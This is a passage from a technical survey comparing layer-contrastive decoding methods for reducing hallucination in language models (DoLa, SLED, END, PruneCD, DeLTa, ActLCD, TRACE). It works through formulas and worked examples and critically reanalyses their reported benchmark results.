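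DoLa uses the lower range of layers for FACTOR and GSM8K, where it probably selects the embedding (layer 0) most often. When the most divergent layer in the news data was in the lower half, it was layer 0 for 97% of ordinary tokens and 87% of name tokens. But when Chuang and colleagues used validation to choose a fixed layer for FACTOR, they got layers 2, 4, 8 and 10, never layer 0. Often selecting the embedding may therefore be why DoLa did worse than the fixed layers on FACTOR.

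Da Silva and colleagues' results suggest a similar pattern in other models. For Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B, TruthfulQA scores were identical to four decimal places whether the range covered the lower half or all of the early layers, so adding the upper half evidently changed few or none of the rule's choices. For Qwen2-7B, the scores with all of the early layers matched those with the upper half alone, so the rule must have chosen almost entirely from the upper half.

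The divergence measure helps explain the preference for low layers. Suppose the final layer gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A flat readout over LLaMA's 32,000 tokens has a divergence of about 0.69 from it, practically the maximum, while a readout that gives the same three tokens 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has a divergence of only 0.03. The rule would therefore pick the flat readout, even though contrasting with it would leave the tokens' order unchanged and contrasting with the more informative one would move the 0.3 token to first place.

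*PruneCD* found that DoLa often selects the earliest layer it can, where the readout contains little information. On 1,000 general-knowledge questions, DoLa's contrast layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the full model. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread across tokens, and its maximum for this model's vocabulary is 11.76. On average, the 25 most likely tokens at the contrast layer included only 0.43 of the final layer's top 25.

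DoLa chooses the contrast layer dynamically, but for most tokens it behaves like a fixed contrast with the lowest layer in its range, so the choice of range largely determines which layer is used. The remaining tokens may still matter, since many of them are names and the dynamic rule beat a fixed layer on most reasoning tests.

### Choosing by the entropy of the readout

Das and colleagues choose the contrast layer by the entropy of each early readout in the candidate range, not by comparison with the final layer, whose prediction may itself be wrong. For TruthfulQA they use the layer with the lowest entropy, meaning the most confident readout, and for the other benchmarks the one with the highest. They justify this difference by the kind of question, but they set the rule once for each benchmark.

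The change did not clearly help by itself. On LLaMA-7B, their rule without extrapolation scored 32.7 on MC1 and 30.2 on MC3, compared with DoLa's 32.2 and 32.1. When both methods used extrapolation, their rule scored higher on both metrics, with 36.1 and 37.0 against DoLa's 34.3 and 33.6. Using the highest-entropy layer instead, which has the flattest readout, lowered these scores to 30.2 and 30.5.

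### Choosing by attention

Sakai and colleagues look at where each layer directs its attention. A layer has several attention heads (32 in LLaMA-7B), and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. If head $k$ of layer $\ell$ gives token $i$ the weight $A_{\ell,k}(i)$, the average over $K$ heads is

$$a_\ell(i) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{\ell,k}(i)$$

They test three rules for choosing the contrast layer $M$ from the candidate range $\mathcal{J}$:

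$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Attention-JSD:}\quad & M = \arg\max_{\ell \in \mathcal{J}} \text{JSD}(a_N \,\|\, a_\ell)\\
\text{Attention-Entropy-Max:}\quad & M = \arg\max_{\ell \in \mathcal{J}} \Big(-\sum_i a_\ell(i)\log a_\ell(i)\Big)\\
\text{Attention-Entropy-Min:}\quad & M = \arg\min_{\ell \in \mathcal{J}} \Big(-\sum_i a_\ell(i)\log a_\ell(i)\Big)
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose there are four tokens so far. A layer that gives each a weight of 0.25 has an attention entropy of 1.39, while one with weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.59. The Max rule would choose the first layer and the Min rule the second. The rules change only how DoLa chooses the layer to contrast with. Sakai and colleagues suggest that concentrated attention may reflect reliance on specific evidence, but they also propose broad attention as a useful signal, so their theory does not predict which rule should work.

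The table gives MC1 and MC3 on TruthfulQA.

| Model | DoLa | Attention-JSD | Entropy-Max | Entropy-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 34.6 / 30.5 | 34.1 / 29.3 | 34.0 / 28.8 | 33.4 / 36.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 30.5 / 32.9 | 32.2 / 36.0 | 32.1 / 35.4 | 30.2 / 34.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.0 / 33.0 | 30.8 / 33.1 | 29.0 / 33.3 | 30.4 / 32.8 |
| LLaMA-65B | 33.3 / 32.7 | 32.3 / 33.8 | 31.0 / 34.6 | 32.4 / 33.9 |
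| Mistral-7B | 35.1 / 29.9 | 35.0 / 30.1 | 35.0 / 29.9 | 35.0 / 29.9 |
| Phi-2 | 33.4 / 30.3 | 35.0 / 28.2 | 33.4 / 28.7 | 29.3 / 34.8 |

DoLa had the highest MC1 score in four of these six models, although Sakai and colleagues write that their rules, especially Attention-JSD and Entropy-Min, consistently outperform it. Entropy-Min's clearest gains were on MC3 in LLaMA-7B and Phi-2, but its MC1 score fell in both models. At 33B, switching from DoLa to Entropy-Max changed the MC1 result on 198 of the 817 questions, 111 for the worse and 87 for the better.

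On LLaMA-7B, Entropy-Min picked a range of layers from 22 to 30, while Attention-JSD picked layer 16 in over 80% of cases, as DoLa did. The high MC3 score with the higher layers agrees with Chuang and colleagues' result for a fixed layer 30. Both results suggest that DoLa's rule often picks too low a layer for this model on TruthfulQA, at least as measured by MC3.

On FACTOR's news passages, all three attention rules scored 65.2% to 65.5% at 33B and 65B, compared with 63.5% for DoLa. Attention probably doesn't explain the gain, because Entropy-Max and Entropy-Min choose layers by opposite criteria and did equally well. Their candidate ranges began at layer 2, because the word embedding (layer 0) has no attention weights, while DoLa's range included layer 0. Leaving out the embedding may explain the gain, and running DoLa without layer 0 would test this.

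Sakai and colleagues also tried Entropy-Min with single heads on LLaMA-7B. They picked the three heads whose layer choices agreed least with the average over all heads. Head 6 alone scored 35.3 on MC1, 64.9 on MC2 and 38.4 on MC3, compared with 32.4, 62.7 and 36.8 for all heads in the same test. To check whether this depended on particular questions, they ranked all 32 heads by MC3 on five random sets of 100 questions. Head 6 came first on three sets and second on another, but missed the top three on the fifth.

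The five sets came from the same benchmark on which head 6 had already done well, so they don't show that head 6 would help on other questions. The choice of heads also doesn't seem to matter in every model. On Mistral-7B, Entropy-Min gave identical scores whether it used all the heads, the first half or the second half.

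## Variants that change the contrast itself, and their head-to-head results

DoLa ranks the tokens that pass the plausibility cut-off by their contrast scores alone, so a token with a final probability of 0.05 can beat one with 0.45. Most later methods keep the final layer's prediction as the main score and use the earlier layers for a smaller correction. The simplest way to do this is to give the contrast a weight λ:

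$$(1-\lambda)\log q_N(x) + \lambda\log\frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)} \;=\; \log q_N(x) - \lambda\log q_M(x)$$

Setting λ = 0 gives plain decoding among the tokens that pass the cut-off, and setting λ = 1 gives DoLa. The table applies this method to the Washington State example, with final-layer probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.05 and early-layer probabilities of 0.50, 0.05 and 0.004.

| Weight λ | Seattle | Olympia | Tacoma |
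|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 1 (DoLa) | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

A small weight on the contrast is enough to move "Olympia" ahead of "Seattle", but the full contrast is too strong and puts "Tacoma" first. DoLa's users can change the candidate range but not the weight.

Most of the comparisons below come from the researchers who proposed the variant being tested, and they had more reason to tune their own method than DoLa. In two cases, a later group tested an earlier group's variant, which gives a better idea of how well that variant works.

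### SLED: a small step on the final logits

In *SLED* (Self Logits Evolution Decoding), Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024) use all the early layers at once. They argue that the information from those layers may also be wrong, so it should adjust the final prediction rather than replace it.

SLED imitates a training step. In training, the data supplies the right token, and each step moves the logits in the direction that makes that token more likely. If the right token is $i$, that direction is $e_i - q_n$, where $q_n$ is the prediction at layer $n$ and $e_i$ is a list with 1 for token $i$ and 0 for every other token. When the model answers a question, the right token is unknown, so SLED estimates it by assuming that the logits move towards the truth between an early layer and the final one.

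Let $f_n$ be the logits at layer $n$ and $f_N$ the final logits. In the first phase, the program compares the actual change with the change that each leading token would call for:

$$m_i^{(n)} = \Big[\max\big(0,\ \cos(f_n - f_N,\ q_n - e_i)\big)\Big]^2$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so each layer votes for the tokens that fit its change best. The second phase adds up the votes over all early layers and scales them to a total of 1, giving each token a share $m_i$. The third phase takes one step of size $s$ from the final logits:

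$$\tilde f_i = f_{N,i} - s\,(q_{N,i} - m_i)$$

A token's logit rises if its share of the votes exceeds its final probability and falls if the share is smaller. The program adjusts only the top tokens, say the top 10 or 20, and excludes the rest.

Suppose there are just two tokens and two early layers, with these invented logits:

| | Olympia | Seattle | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer A | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.50 for Olympia |
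| Early layer B | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.20 for Seattle |
| Final layer | 2.0 | 2.2 | |

From layer A to the final layer, only the logit of "Olympia" rises. From layer B, both logits rise, but that of "Seattle" rises more. "Olympia" gets 0.50 of the 0.70 votes, a share of 0.71, although its probability at the final layer is 0.45. With a step size of 1, its logit rises to 2.26 and that of "Seattle" falls to 1.94. This gives "Olympia" a probability of 0.58, and it becomes the next word.

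A weakness of the formula is that the weight of a layer's vote changes if the same constant is added to all its logits. The layer's prediction stays the same, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. In this example, adding 2 to both of layer B's logits would raise its vote for "Seattle" from 0.20 to 1.00, and "Seattle" would win.

Zhang, Juan and colleagues checked their main assumption on thousands of tokens and found that the change in logits usually had a positive cosine similarity with the direction for the correct token. This is fairly weak support, because training makes the final layer better than the early ones at predicting the next token. Some agreement is therefore likely even if the change does not help on questions the model gets wrong.

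They report that SLED improves accuracy on Gemma, Qwen, Mixtral and gpt-oss models with 1 to 45 billion parameters. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested SLED and DoLa as baselines for its own method, ActLCD, and found much less benefit. The table gives each method's combined TruthfulQA score for truthfulness and informativeness, judged by GPT-4o-mini, and its accuracy on GSM8K's arithmetic problems.

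| Model | TruthfulQA: plain | DoLa | SLED | ActLCD | GSM8K: plain | DoLa | SLED | ActLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 40.8 | 27.5 | 44.7 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 56.7 | 63.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56.1 | 48.4 | 41.9 | 57.4 | 60.1 | 57.0 | 61.0 | 64.1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 37.9 | 51.8 | 38.0 | 57.7 | 53.2 | 51.1 | 53.5 | 59.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.1 | 41.8 | 29.4 | 43.4 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
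| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 42.4 | 44.7 | 39.8 | 50.5 | 70.4 | 66.2 | 69.0 | 70.8 |

SLED made little difference on most models and lowered GLM-4's TruthfulQA score by 14 points. A coding error is unlikely to explain these results, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues first reproduced eight published SLED scores on Llama 2 models to within about 0.6 points.

The choice of settings matters more. Each model was tested with six combinations of step size and number of tokens, all on GSM8K. For four of the five models, the GSM8K score in the main comparison is the best of those six runs, so even SLED's gains of 0.4 to 0.8 points there are probably too high. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the reported score is 69.0%, although another setting reached 70.4%. TruthfulQA might also need different settings from arithmetic.

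The same runs show a sharp limit on the step size. On Llama-3.1-8B, raising it from 2 to 3 cut GSM8K accuracy from 56.7% to 36.7%, and on Mistral from 53.5% to 36.6%. The formula suggests a reason. Suppose the votes carry no information and two tokens get equal shares. If their final logits differ by $g$ and they hold all the probability, the step changes the gap to

$$g - s\tanh(g/2)$$

A step size of up to 2 narrows the gap between the top two tokens but never reverses their order. At a step size of 3, the second token overtakes the first whenever the first has a probability below about 93%. Uninformative votes would therefore make SLED behave like greedy decoding at small step sizes and damage its output at larger ones, which is roughly what happened on these two models. On Gemma 2, a step size of 3 lowered scores by only one to three points.

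### END: a separate measure for each token

DoLa uses the same contrast layer for every candidate at a given position. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) object in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* that the probabilities of different tokens rise at different layers. When Llama-2-7B was about to name Sun Yat-sen, they saw the probabilities of several surnames jump at different upper layers, so no single layer would capture all of these changes.

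Their method, END, follows each candidate through a block of layers $\mathcal{J}$. It divides the token's probability at each layer by its total over the block and calculates the entropy of the result:

$$r_\ell(x) = \frac{q_\ell(x)}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal{J}} q_j(x)}, \qquad E(x) = -\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{J}} r_\ell(x)\log r_\ell(x)$$

A token whose probability is about the same at every layer has a high entropy, while one that appears suddenly has a low entropy. END then reduces the final probability of the steady tokens:

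$$\text{score}(x) = q_N(x)\,e^{-\lambda E(x)}$$

(The published entropy formula lacks the minus sign. Taken literally, it would favour the steady tokens, contrary to Wu and colleagues' explanation.)

Suppose "Seattle" has probabilities of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.45 over four layers, and "Olympia" has 0.01, 0.02, 0.07 and 0.35. Their entropies across the layers are 1.38 and 0.71. With λ at 1, "Seattle" scores 0.11 and "Olympia" scores 0.17, so "Olympia" ranks first. But entropy ignores the order of the layers. If the four probabilities for "Olympia" were reversed, its entropy would be the same, and its score would differ only because its final probability would be 0.01 instead of 0.35.

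END can also change a prediction by only a limited amount. The entropy over 16 layers lies between 0 and log 16, so the correction can multiply one token's odds against another's by at most $16^\lambda$. Wu and colleagues set λ between 0.25 and 0.5 for multiple-choice tests, which puts this maximum between 2 and 4. For free-form answers they used values from 1 to 3, which puts it between 16 and 4,096.

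The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B-chat, the only model on which they compared END with DoLa.

| Test | Plain | DoLa | END |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful | 58.4 | 61.9 | 66.7 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 39.4 | 49.0 | 61.2 |
| TruthfulQA, refusals | 20.3 | 14.0 | 5.5 |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 33.5 | 33.7 | 34.4 |
| FACTOR, news | 64.7 | 61.7 | 65.6 |
| FACTOR, expert questions | 64.8 | 47.9 | 66.5 |
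| TriviaQA, exact match | 44.4 | 45.2 | 46.9 |

END's gain is large only on free-form TruthfulQA answers. Much of that gain comes from fewer refusals, but the truthful share also rose by eight points. On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, however, END raised the combined score from 40.8% to 62.1% while the truthful share fell from 73.6% to 70.8%. The model refused less often and gave more false answers, as LLaMA-33B had done with DoLa. Wu and colleagues did not test DoLa on Qwen2-7B-Instruct. On an earlier version of Mistral-7B, END disrupted the generated text, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the model's weak original predictions.

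### PruneCD: remove layers from the middle

Like DoLa, *PruneCD* contrasts a model with a weaker version of itself, but it makes that version by skipping a few middle layers and running all the others, rather than by reading a nearly flat prediction from an early layer. On the same 1,000 questions used to measure how flat DoLa's readouts were, the pruned model's predictions had an average entropy of 2.27, compared with 1.37 for the full model. On average, the pruned model's 25 most likely tokens included 15.5 of the full model's top 25.

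To choose the layers, the researchers remove one at a time and measure how far MC1 falls on TruthfulQA validation questions. They then take the layers that caused the largest drops and remove them all at once. A 32-layer model needs at most 32 single-layer tests, while trying every combination of four layers would take 35,960. The search can miss layers that matter only in combination. It also selects layers by their effect on one benchmark, and removing a layer may lower MC1 even if that layer doesn't store facts.

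The contrast uses the weight λ introduced at the start of this section. The researchers searched λ values from 1.0 to 1.5 for TruthfulQA and from 0.1 to 0.3 for the other question-answering tests. The lower range keeps at least 70% of the weight on the model's own prediction.

They also tested END, using their own code because they found no public version. The table gives each method's combined TruthfulQA score and GSM8K accuracy on the instruction-tuned versions of the models.

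| Model | TruthfulQA: plain | DoLa | END | PruneCD | GSM8K: plain | DoLa | END | PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.3 | 52.6 | 41.4 | 79.0 | 77.2 | 78.2 | 77.6 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.9 | 53.4 | 35.1 | 60.0 | 66.0 | 66.4 | 61.8 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.6 | 51.2 | 44.1 | 58.1 | 35.9 | 36.4 | 35.9 | 39.0 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 59.8 | 71.2 | 70.7 | 77.3 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 51.4 | 54.1 |

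END did much worse in the rerun than in its own paper. On Mistral-7B-v0.3, Wu and colleagues reported that it raised the combined score by 23 points and truthfulness by nearly seven. In the rerun, the combined score rose by 11 points and truthfulness did not improve. The new code may partly explain the gap, but END's results evidently depend on details of the implementation or the test.

The researchers attribute PruneCD's own high combined score of 79.0 on Llama-3.1-8B to how the judge model rates expressions of uncertainty. The prompt tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain. With PruneCD, the model often gives that reply and then explains why it is uncertain. The judge model counts the reply as truthful because it asserts nothing false, and as informative because it includes a reason. Such replies may be useful, but they don't answer the question.

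The GSM8K results are better evidence that the method helps, because they don't depend on the judge. PruneCD gained 2.6 to 4.6 points on every model, about 1.9 to 3.7 times the standard error of a single score. Most of the gain on the Llama models remained when the researchers fixed λ at 0.2 for all tests and chose the number of removed layers using only TruthfulQA. The 8B model still scored 81.4%, the 3B model 69.5% and the 1B model 37.9%.

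The method improved accuracy only slightly on questions that mainly require recall. TriviaQA accuracy rose from 67.0% to 67.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and by about one point on the other models. If the contrast worked by bringing out facts stored in the removed layers, accuracy should have risen at least as much on TriviaQA as on arithmetic. The contrast may instead penalise careless errors that a damaged model makes more often, as the amateur model did in Li and colleagues' original two-model method.

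### Extending the trend past the final layer

DoLa treats the final layer's prediction as the best the model can make. Das and colleagues suspect that the probabilities of some answers would keep rising if the network were deeper, so before DoLa's subtraction they extend the trend of certain token probabilities to an imaginary later layer.

The program first checks whether the prediction is still changing by comparing the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the last two layers with the divergence one layer earlier. It extrapolates only if the two differ by more than a set proportion. It then takes the most likely tokens and keeps those whose probability rises or falls steadily over about the last ten layers. It fits a straight line to each token's probabilities and extends it three to five layers past the final layer. In LLaMA-65B, it fits the line to layers 71 to 80 and extends it to layer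 85.

Suppose the probability of "Florida" falls by 0.01 per layer to 0.22 at the final layer, while that of the correct answer, "Arizona", rises by 0.01 per layer to 0.20. Extending these trends in a straight line for five more layers gives "Florida" 0.17 and "Arizona" 0.25. The method then divides these values by the probabilities at the contrast layer, as DoLa does.

The table gives the scores for plain decoding, DoLa and extrapolation, in that order. Das and colleagues tested only the original LLaMA models.

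| Model | MC1 | MC3 | Truthful and informative | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 / 32.2 / 36.1 | 19.2 / 32.1 / 37.0 | 26.9 / 40.8 / 42.2 | 10.8 / 10.5 / 11.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 / 28.9 / 32.1 | 20.8 / 34.8 / 37.9 | 32.4 / 44.6 / 47.0 | 16.7 / 18.0 / 19.3 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 / 30.5 / 29.9 | 24.2 / 34.0 / 35.2 | 31.7 / 49.1 / 50.3 | 33.8 / 35.5 / 38.4 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 / 31.1 / 32.4 | 22.7 / 34.3 / 34.6 | 34.8 / 49.2 / 51.4 | 51.2 / 54.0 / 54.6 |

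Extrapolation beats DoLa in 15 of the 16 comparisons, but 11 of those leads are smaller than three points. The DoLa figures are those Chuang and colleagues published, so differences in the two groups' code could also explain a small lead. On LLaMA-7B, extrapolation without contrast raised MC1 by only 1.2 points and MC3 by 4.3. Extending every token's trend instead of only the steady trends reduced the full method's MC1 from 36.1 to 30.5.

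*DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) replaces the subtraction with a straight line fitted to each token's logits from a middle layer to the final one. The line's value at an imaginary layer after it becomes the token's new logit. For example, if "Olympia" has logits of 8, 9 and 10 at layers 30 to 32, the line gives 11 at layer 33. "Seattle", with 10.0, 10.2 and 10.1, reaches only 10.2, so "Olympia" overtakes it.

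With only two layers, this is another way of adding a weak contrast. A line through layers $M$ and $N$, read at layer $L$, gives

$$f_N + \frac{L-N}{N-M}\,(f_N - f_M)$$

Extrapolating from layers 16 and 32 to an imaginary layer 33 adds one-sixteenth of the difference between the two layers. That corresponds to a λ of about 0.06, so the final layer's prediction keeps most of its influence.

He and colleagues also applied the plausibility cut-off to the model's ordinary output without any contrast, a control that the original Vicuna QA test lacked. The table compares this control with DoLa using each of its two candidate layer ranges.

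| Model and test | Plain | Cut-off only | DoLa, lower half | DoLa, upper half | DeLTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 64.1 | 60.7 | 62.9 | 55.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 39.1 | 44.1 | 41.9 | 33.6 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 78.7 | 81.6 | 76.3 | 67.9 | 81.6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, TruthfulQA | 53.8 | 40.9 | 42.9 | 42.9 | 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, TriviaQA | 51.3 | 54.5 | 53.2 | 53.3 | 54.1 |
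| Mistral-7B-v0.1, GSM8K | 31.0 | 35.8 | 33.4 | 33.7 | 38.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 44.0 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.5 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 50.0 | 53.8 | 53.2 | 53.1 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 42.8 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 |

The cut-off can't change a greedy choice, so the plain baseline must have sampled its tokens at random. Part of each method's gain over that baseline therefore comes from no longer sampling unlikely tokens. Counting two further tests, StrategyQA and Natural Questions, the cut-off alone beat DoLa in 10 of 15 comparisons, even when the better of DoLa's two candidate ranges was chosen after the fact. In those 10, adding DoLa's contrast lowered the score. On TruthfulQA, DoLa scored higher than the cut-off alone in all three comparisons, but lower than plain sampling in two of them.

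DeLTa did not beat the cut-off on TriviaQA or Natural Questions either. It matched the cut-off on Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 and scored slightly lower on Mistral. It did better on reasoning, beating the cut-off by 2.8 to 6.1 points on StrategyQA and by up to 2.4 on GSM8K. He et al. write that DeLTa beats the best baseline by two points on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1, but their table shows DoLa only 0.4 points behind.

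DeLTa is also slow. It raised the time per token from 30 to 154 milliseconds on Llama-3.1-8B and from 37 to 135 on Mistral.

### Deciding when to contrast, and in which direction

Zhang, Chen and colleagues keep DoLa's contrast but train a small network to decide whether to apply it to each token. They argue that contrasting every token disturbs words that were already right, and that one early mistake can spoil the rest of a long answer. They used GPT-4o to label each token by marking the false parts of model outputs. They then trained the network with rewards of 1 for using the contrast on a token labelled as an error, 2 for leaving a correct token alone, −1 for an unnecessary contrast and −5 for a missed one.

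ActLCD beat plain decoding and DoLa on all ten scores in the earlier table. It also raised StrategyQA accuracy on all five models, by 0.4 to 7.5 points, while DoLa lowered it on three. But unlike the other variants, ActLCD requires labelled examples. The labelling prompt for TruthfulQA includes the benchmark's reference answers, so the network may partly learn what errors look like on that benchmark.

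In a test further from the usual benchmarks, Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked nine models to recommend Python and JavaScript packages and checked whether the packages existed. DoLa reduced the share of invented packages in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and language and increased it in 10. Its worst result was on CodeGemma, where the JavaScript rate rose from 12.9% to 22.4%. ActLCD reduced the share in 17 combinations. If ActLCD's switch works as described, much of DoLa's harm comes from applying the contrast where it is unnecessary.

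They also tried using the contrast only when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, which needs no training. This did no better than DoLa on most models. That is not surprising, because the cut-off already prevents DoLa from changing a choice above 91% confidence, so with a threshold of 85% the contrast can act only between 85% and 91%. Using the contrast only when confidence is low would be more promising.

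The same study's newer measurements of DoLa's speed support the earlier estimate that large vocabularies slow it down. DoLa took 1.13 times as long per token as greedy decoding on Mistral, which has a vocabulary of about 33,000 tokens, and 1.54 times as long on Gemma 2, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000. The policy network in ActLCD added another 3% to 5%.

In *TRACE*, Ranade (2026) questions the direction of the contrast. DoLa relies on the true answer gaining probability in the later layers. In one of Ranade's examples, which asks for a birthplace, the correct answer, "Vestfold", is strongest in the earliest layers, and the later layers replace it with "Oslo". Subtracting an early layer would push the correct answer down further.

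TRACE works on a list of possible answers and scores each one at every layer by its average log-probability per token. It first measures whether the layers differ only in how strongly they prefer one group of answers to another, or whether they rank the answers in different ways. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the amounts of variation along each independent direction, the measure is

$$d = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots}$$

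$d$ is 1 when all the variation is in one direction and 2 when it is split equally between two. When $d$ is low, TRACE either combines the final scores with a second set drawn from the other layers or returns to an earlier state, depending on a number calculated from the model's weights. When $d$ is high, TRACE looks for the layer that most strongly favors one answer. It adopts that layer's answer only if the final layer is uncertain and a middle layer is clearly less uncertain.

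Ranade gives a short proof that mixing two sets of scores can't always put a given answer first. If the final scores for three answers are 3, 2 and 1 and the second set is 2, 3 and 1, no mixture of the two puts the third answer first, even with negative weights. A layer that scores the third answer much higher than the others can still put it first.

With the same settings on 15 models and three benchmarks, TRACE raised all 45 MC1 scores, by 12.3 points on average and by 47.2 at most. These gains are unusually large for a method that uses no labels, and the comparisons here include no rerun by another group. Averaging scores per token avoids the reward for length that raised DoLa's first MC2 scores. TRACE needs a list of candidate answers, so these results do not show that it would improve open-ended text.

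### DoLa's scores as a baseline

The comparisons differ in how well they tuned DoLa. Das and colleagues copied its published scores. Wu and colleagues reran it for free-form answers but took its multiple-choice scores from earlier work. He and colleagues reported results for both ranges of candidate layers, and *PruneCD* used the better range for each benchmark. DoLa still had only two settings there, while PruneCD had six numbers of removed layers on the 8B model and a range of values for λ. Testing DoLa with an adjustable λ would show how much of PruneCD's advantage comes from better predictions and how much from a gentler contrast.

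Fixing the settings in advance removed DoLa's small GSM8K gains on two of the three Llama models. *PruneCD* took the range that worked best for TruthfulQA's MC1 and used it for every test. With that range, DoLa's GSM8K accuracy on Llama-3.2-3B fell from 66.4% to 64.7%, below the 66.0% for plain decoding. The PruneCD method also lost some accuracy with fixed settings but stayed above plain decoding on all the tests.

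The missing softmax probably affects only the oldest of these comparisons. Das and colleagues kept DoLa's settings, and their MC2 scores all lie between 63.7 and 67.0, close to DoLa's range without the softmax. On newer models, DoLa didn't raise MC2, which went from 50.6 to 50.5 on Llama-2-7B-chat in Wu and colleagues' table and from 58.6 to 56.7 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *PruneCD*. END's formula also has no final softmax, but its correction can only lower a token's score, so it can't favor long answers as DoLa's raw contrast did.

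Papers calculate the combined score for free-form TruthfulQA answers differently. Chuang and colleagues reported the share of answers that were both truthful and informative. The figures in *PruneCD* and in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' table are the truthful share multiplied by the informative share. If half of a model's answers were refusals and the other half were informative falsehoods, the first method would give 0% and the second 25%.

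Four studies tested DoLa on a version of Llama-3.1-8B. The table lists results for plain decoding first and DoLa second. He and colleagues' figures are for the upper half of the layers.

| Study | Truthful | Informative | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 50.8 → 49.2 | 90.1 → 99.3 | 44.0 → 48.5 |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 42.0 → 46.8 | 66.6 → 87.2 | 28.0 → 40.8 |
| *PruneCD* | 88.9 → 79.1 | 42.0 → 66.5 | 37.3 → 52.6 |
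| Ryu and colleagues | 62.9 → 57.2 | 69.9 → 65.0 | 44.4 → 39.3 |

The truthful share under plain decoding ranges from 42% to 89%, so the prompt, the judge and the version of the model matter far more than the decoding method. DoLa raised the combined score in three of the studies but raised the truthful share in only one. In *PruneCD*, the share of false answers went from 11% to 21%, while the combined score rose by 15 points.

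## Reruns on other models: where the gain holds and where it disappears

Almost all of the 2023 evidence for DoLa came from one family of models, the original LLaMA. Two later studies each compared DoLa with plain decoding on ten models and got different results. Da Silva and colleagues found that the gain on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice form disappeared on most newer models, while Sakai and colleagues found higher MC1 and MC3 scores with DoLa on all ten of theirs. Both groups tested Mistral-7B-v0.1. With DoLa, its MC2 score stayed at 48 in da Silva's study and rose from 48.0 to 56.3 in Sakai's.

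### A rerun with the softmax in place

Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models from seven families and included the softmax that Chuang and colleagues had left out, so answers no longer got higher totals for being long. They first tried four candidate layer ranges for each model, with the cut-off fraction α fixed at 0.1. The ranges were the lower half, the middle half, the upper half and all the early layers for the seven smaller models, and the four quarters of the network for the three large ones. They kept the range with the best MC1 score, or the best accuracy on FACTOR, and then tried six values of α from 0 to 0.9.

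The table gives their main results in per cent, with plain decoding first, then DoLa at its best setting. The second column gives the number of training tokens in trillions.

| Model | Training tokens | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | FACTOR, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.3 | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 18 → 23 | 51 → 48 |
| LLaMA-7B | 1 | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 19 → 28 | 58 → 63 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2 | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 21 → 21 | 72 → 73 |
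| OLMo-7B | 2.75 | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 19 → 19 | 67 → 67 |
| Mistral-7B | unknown | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 24 → 24 | 76 → 76 |
| Llama-3-8B | over 15 | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 24 → 24 | 76 → 76 |
| Qwen2-7B | over 7 | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 30 → 30 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama-2-70B | 2 | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 27 → 27 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama-3-70B | over 15 | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 28 → 28 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen2-72B | over 7 | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 33 → 30 | 82 → 82 |

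DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's MC2 score by 11 points, compared with 23 in the original paper. On Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral and OLMo, it changed no TruthfulQA score by more than half a point. The researchers chose each setting by its score on the same questions they used for the reported results, which favours DoLa, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain the missing gains.

In the search over α, the best value for those four models was 0, which removes the cut-off. When the early readout is also nearly flat, DoLa with a softmax gives almost the same probabilities as plain decoding. Mistral scored 31.6, 48.2 and 23.9 with DoLa and 31.6, 48.1 and 23.9 without it, which is consistent with this.

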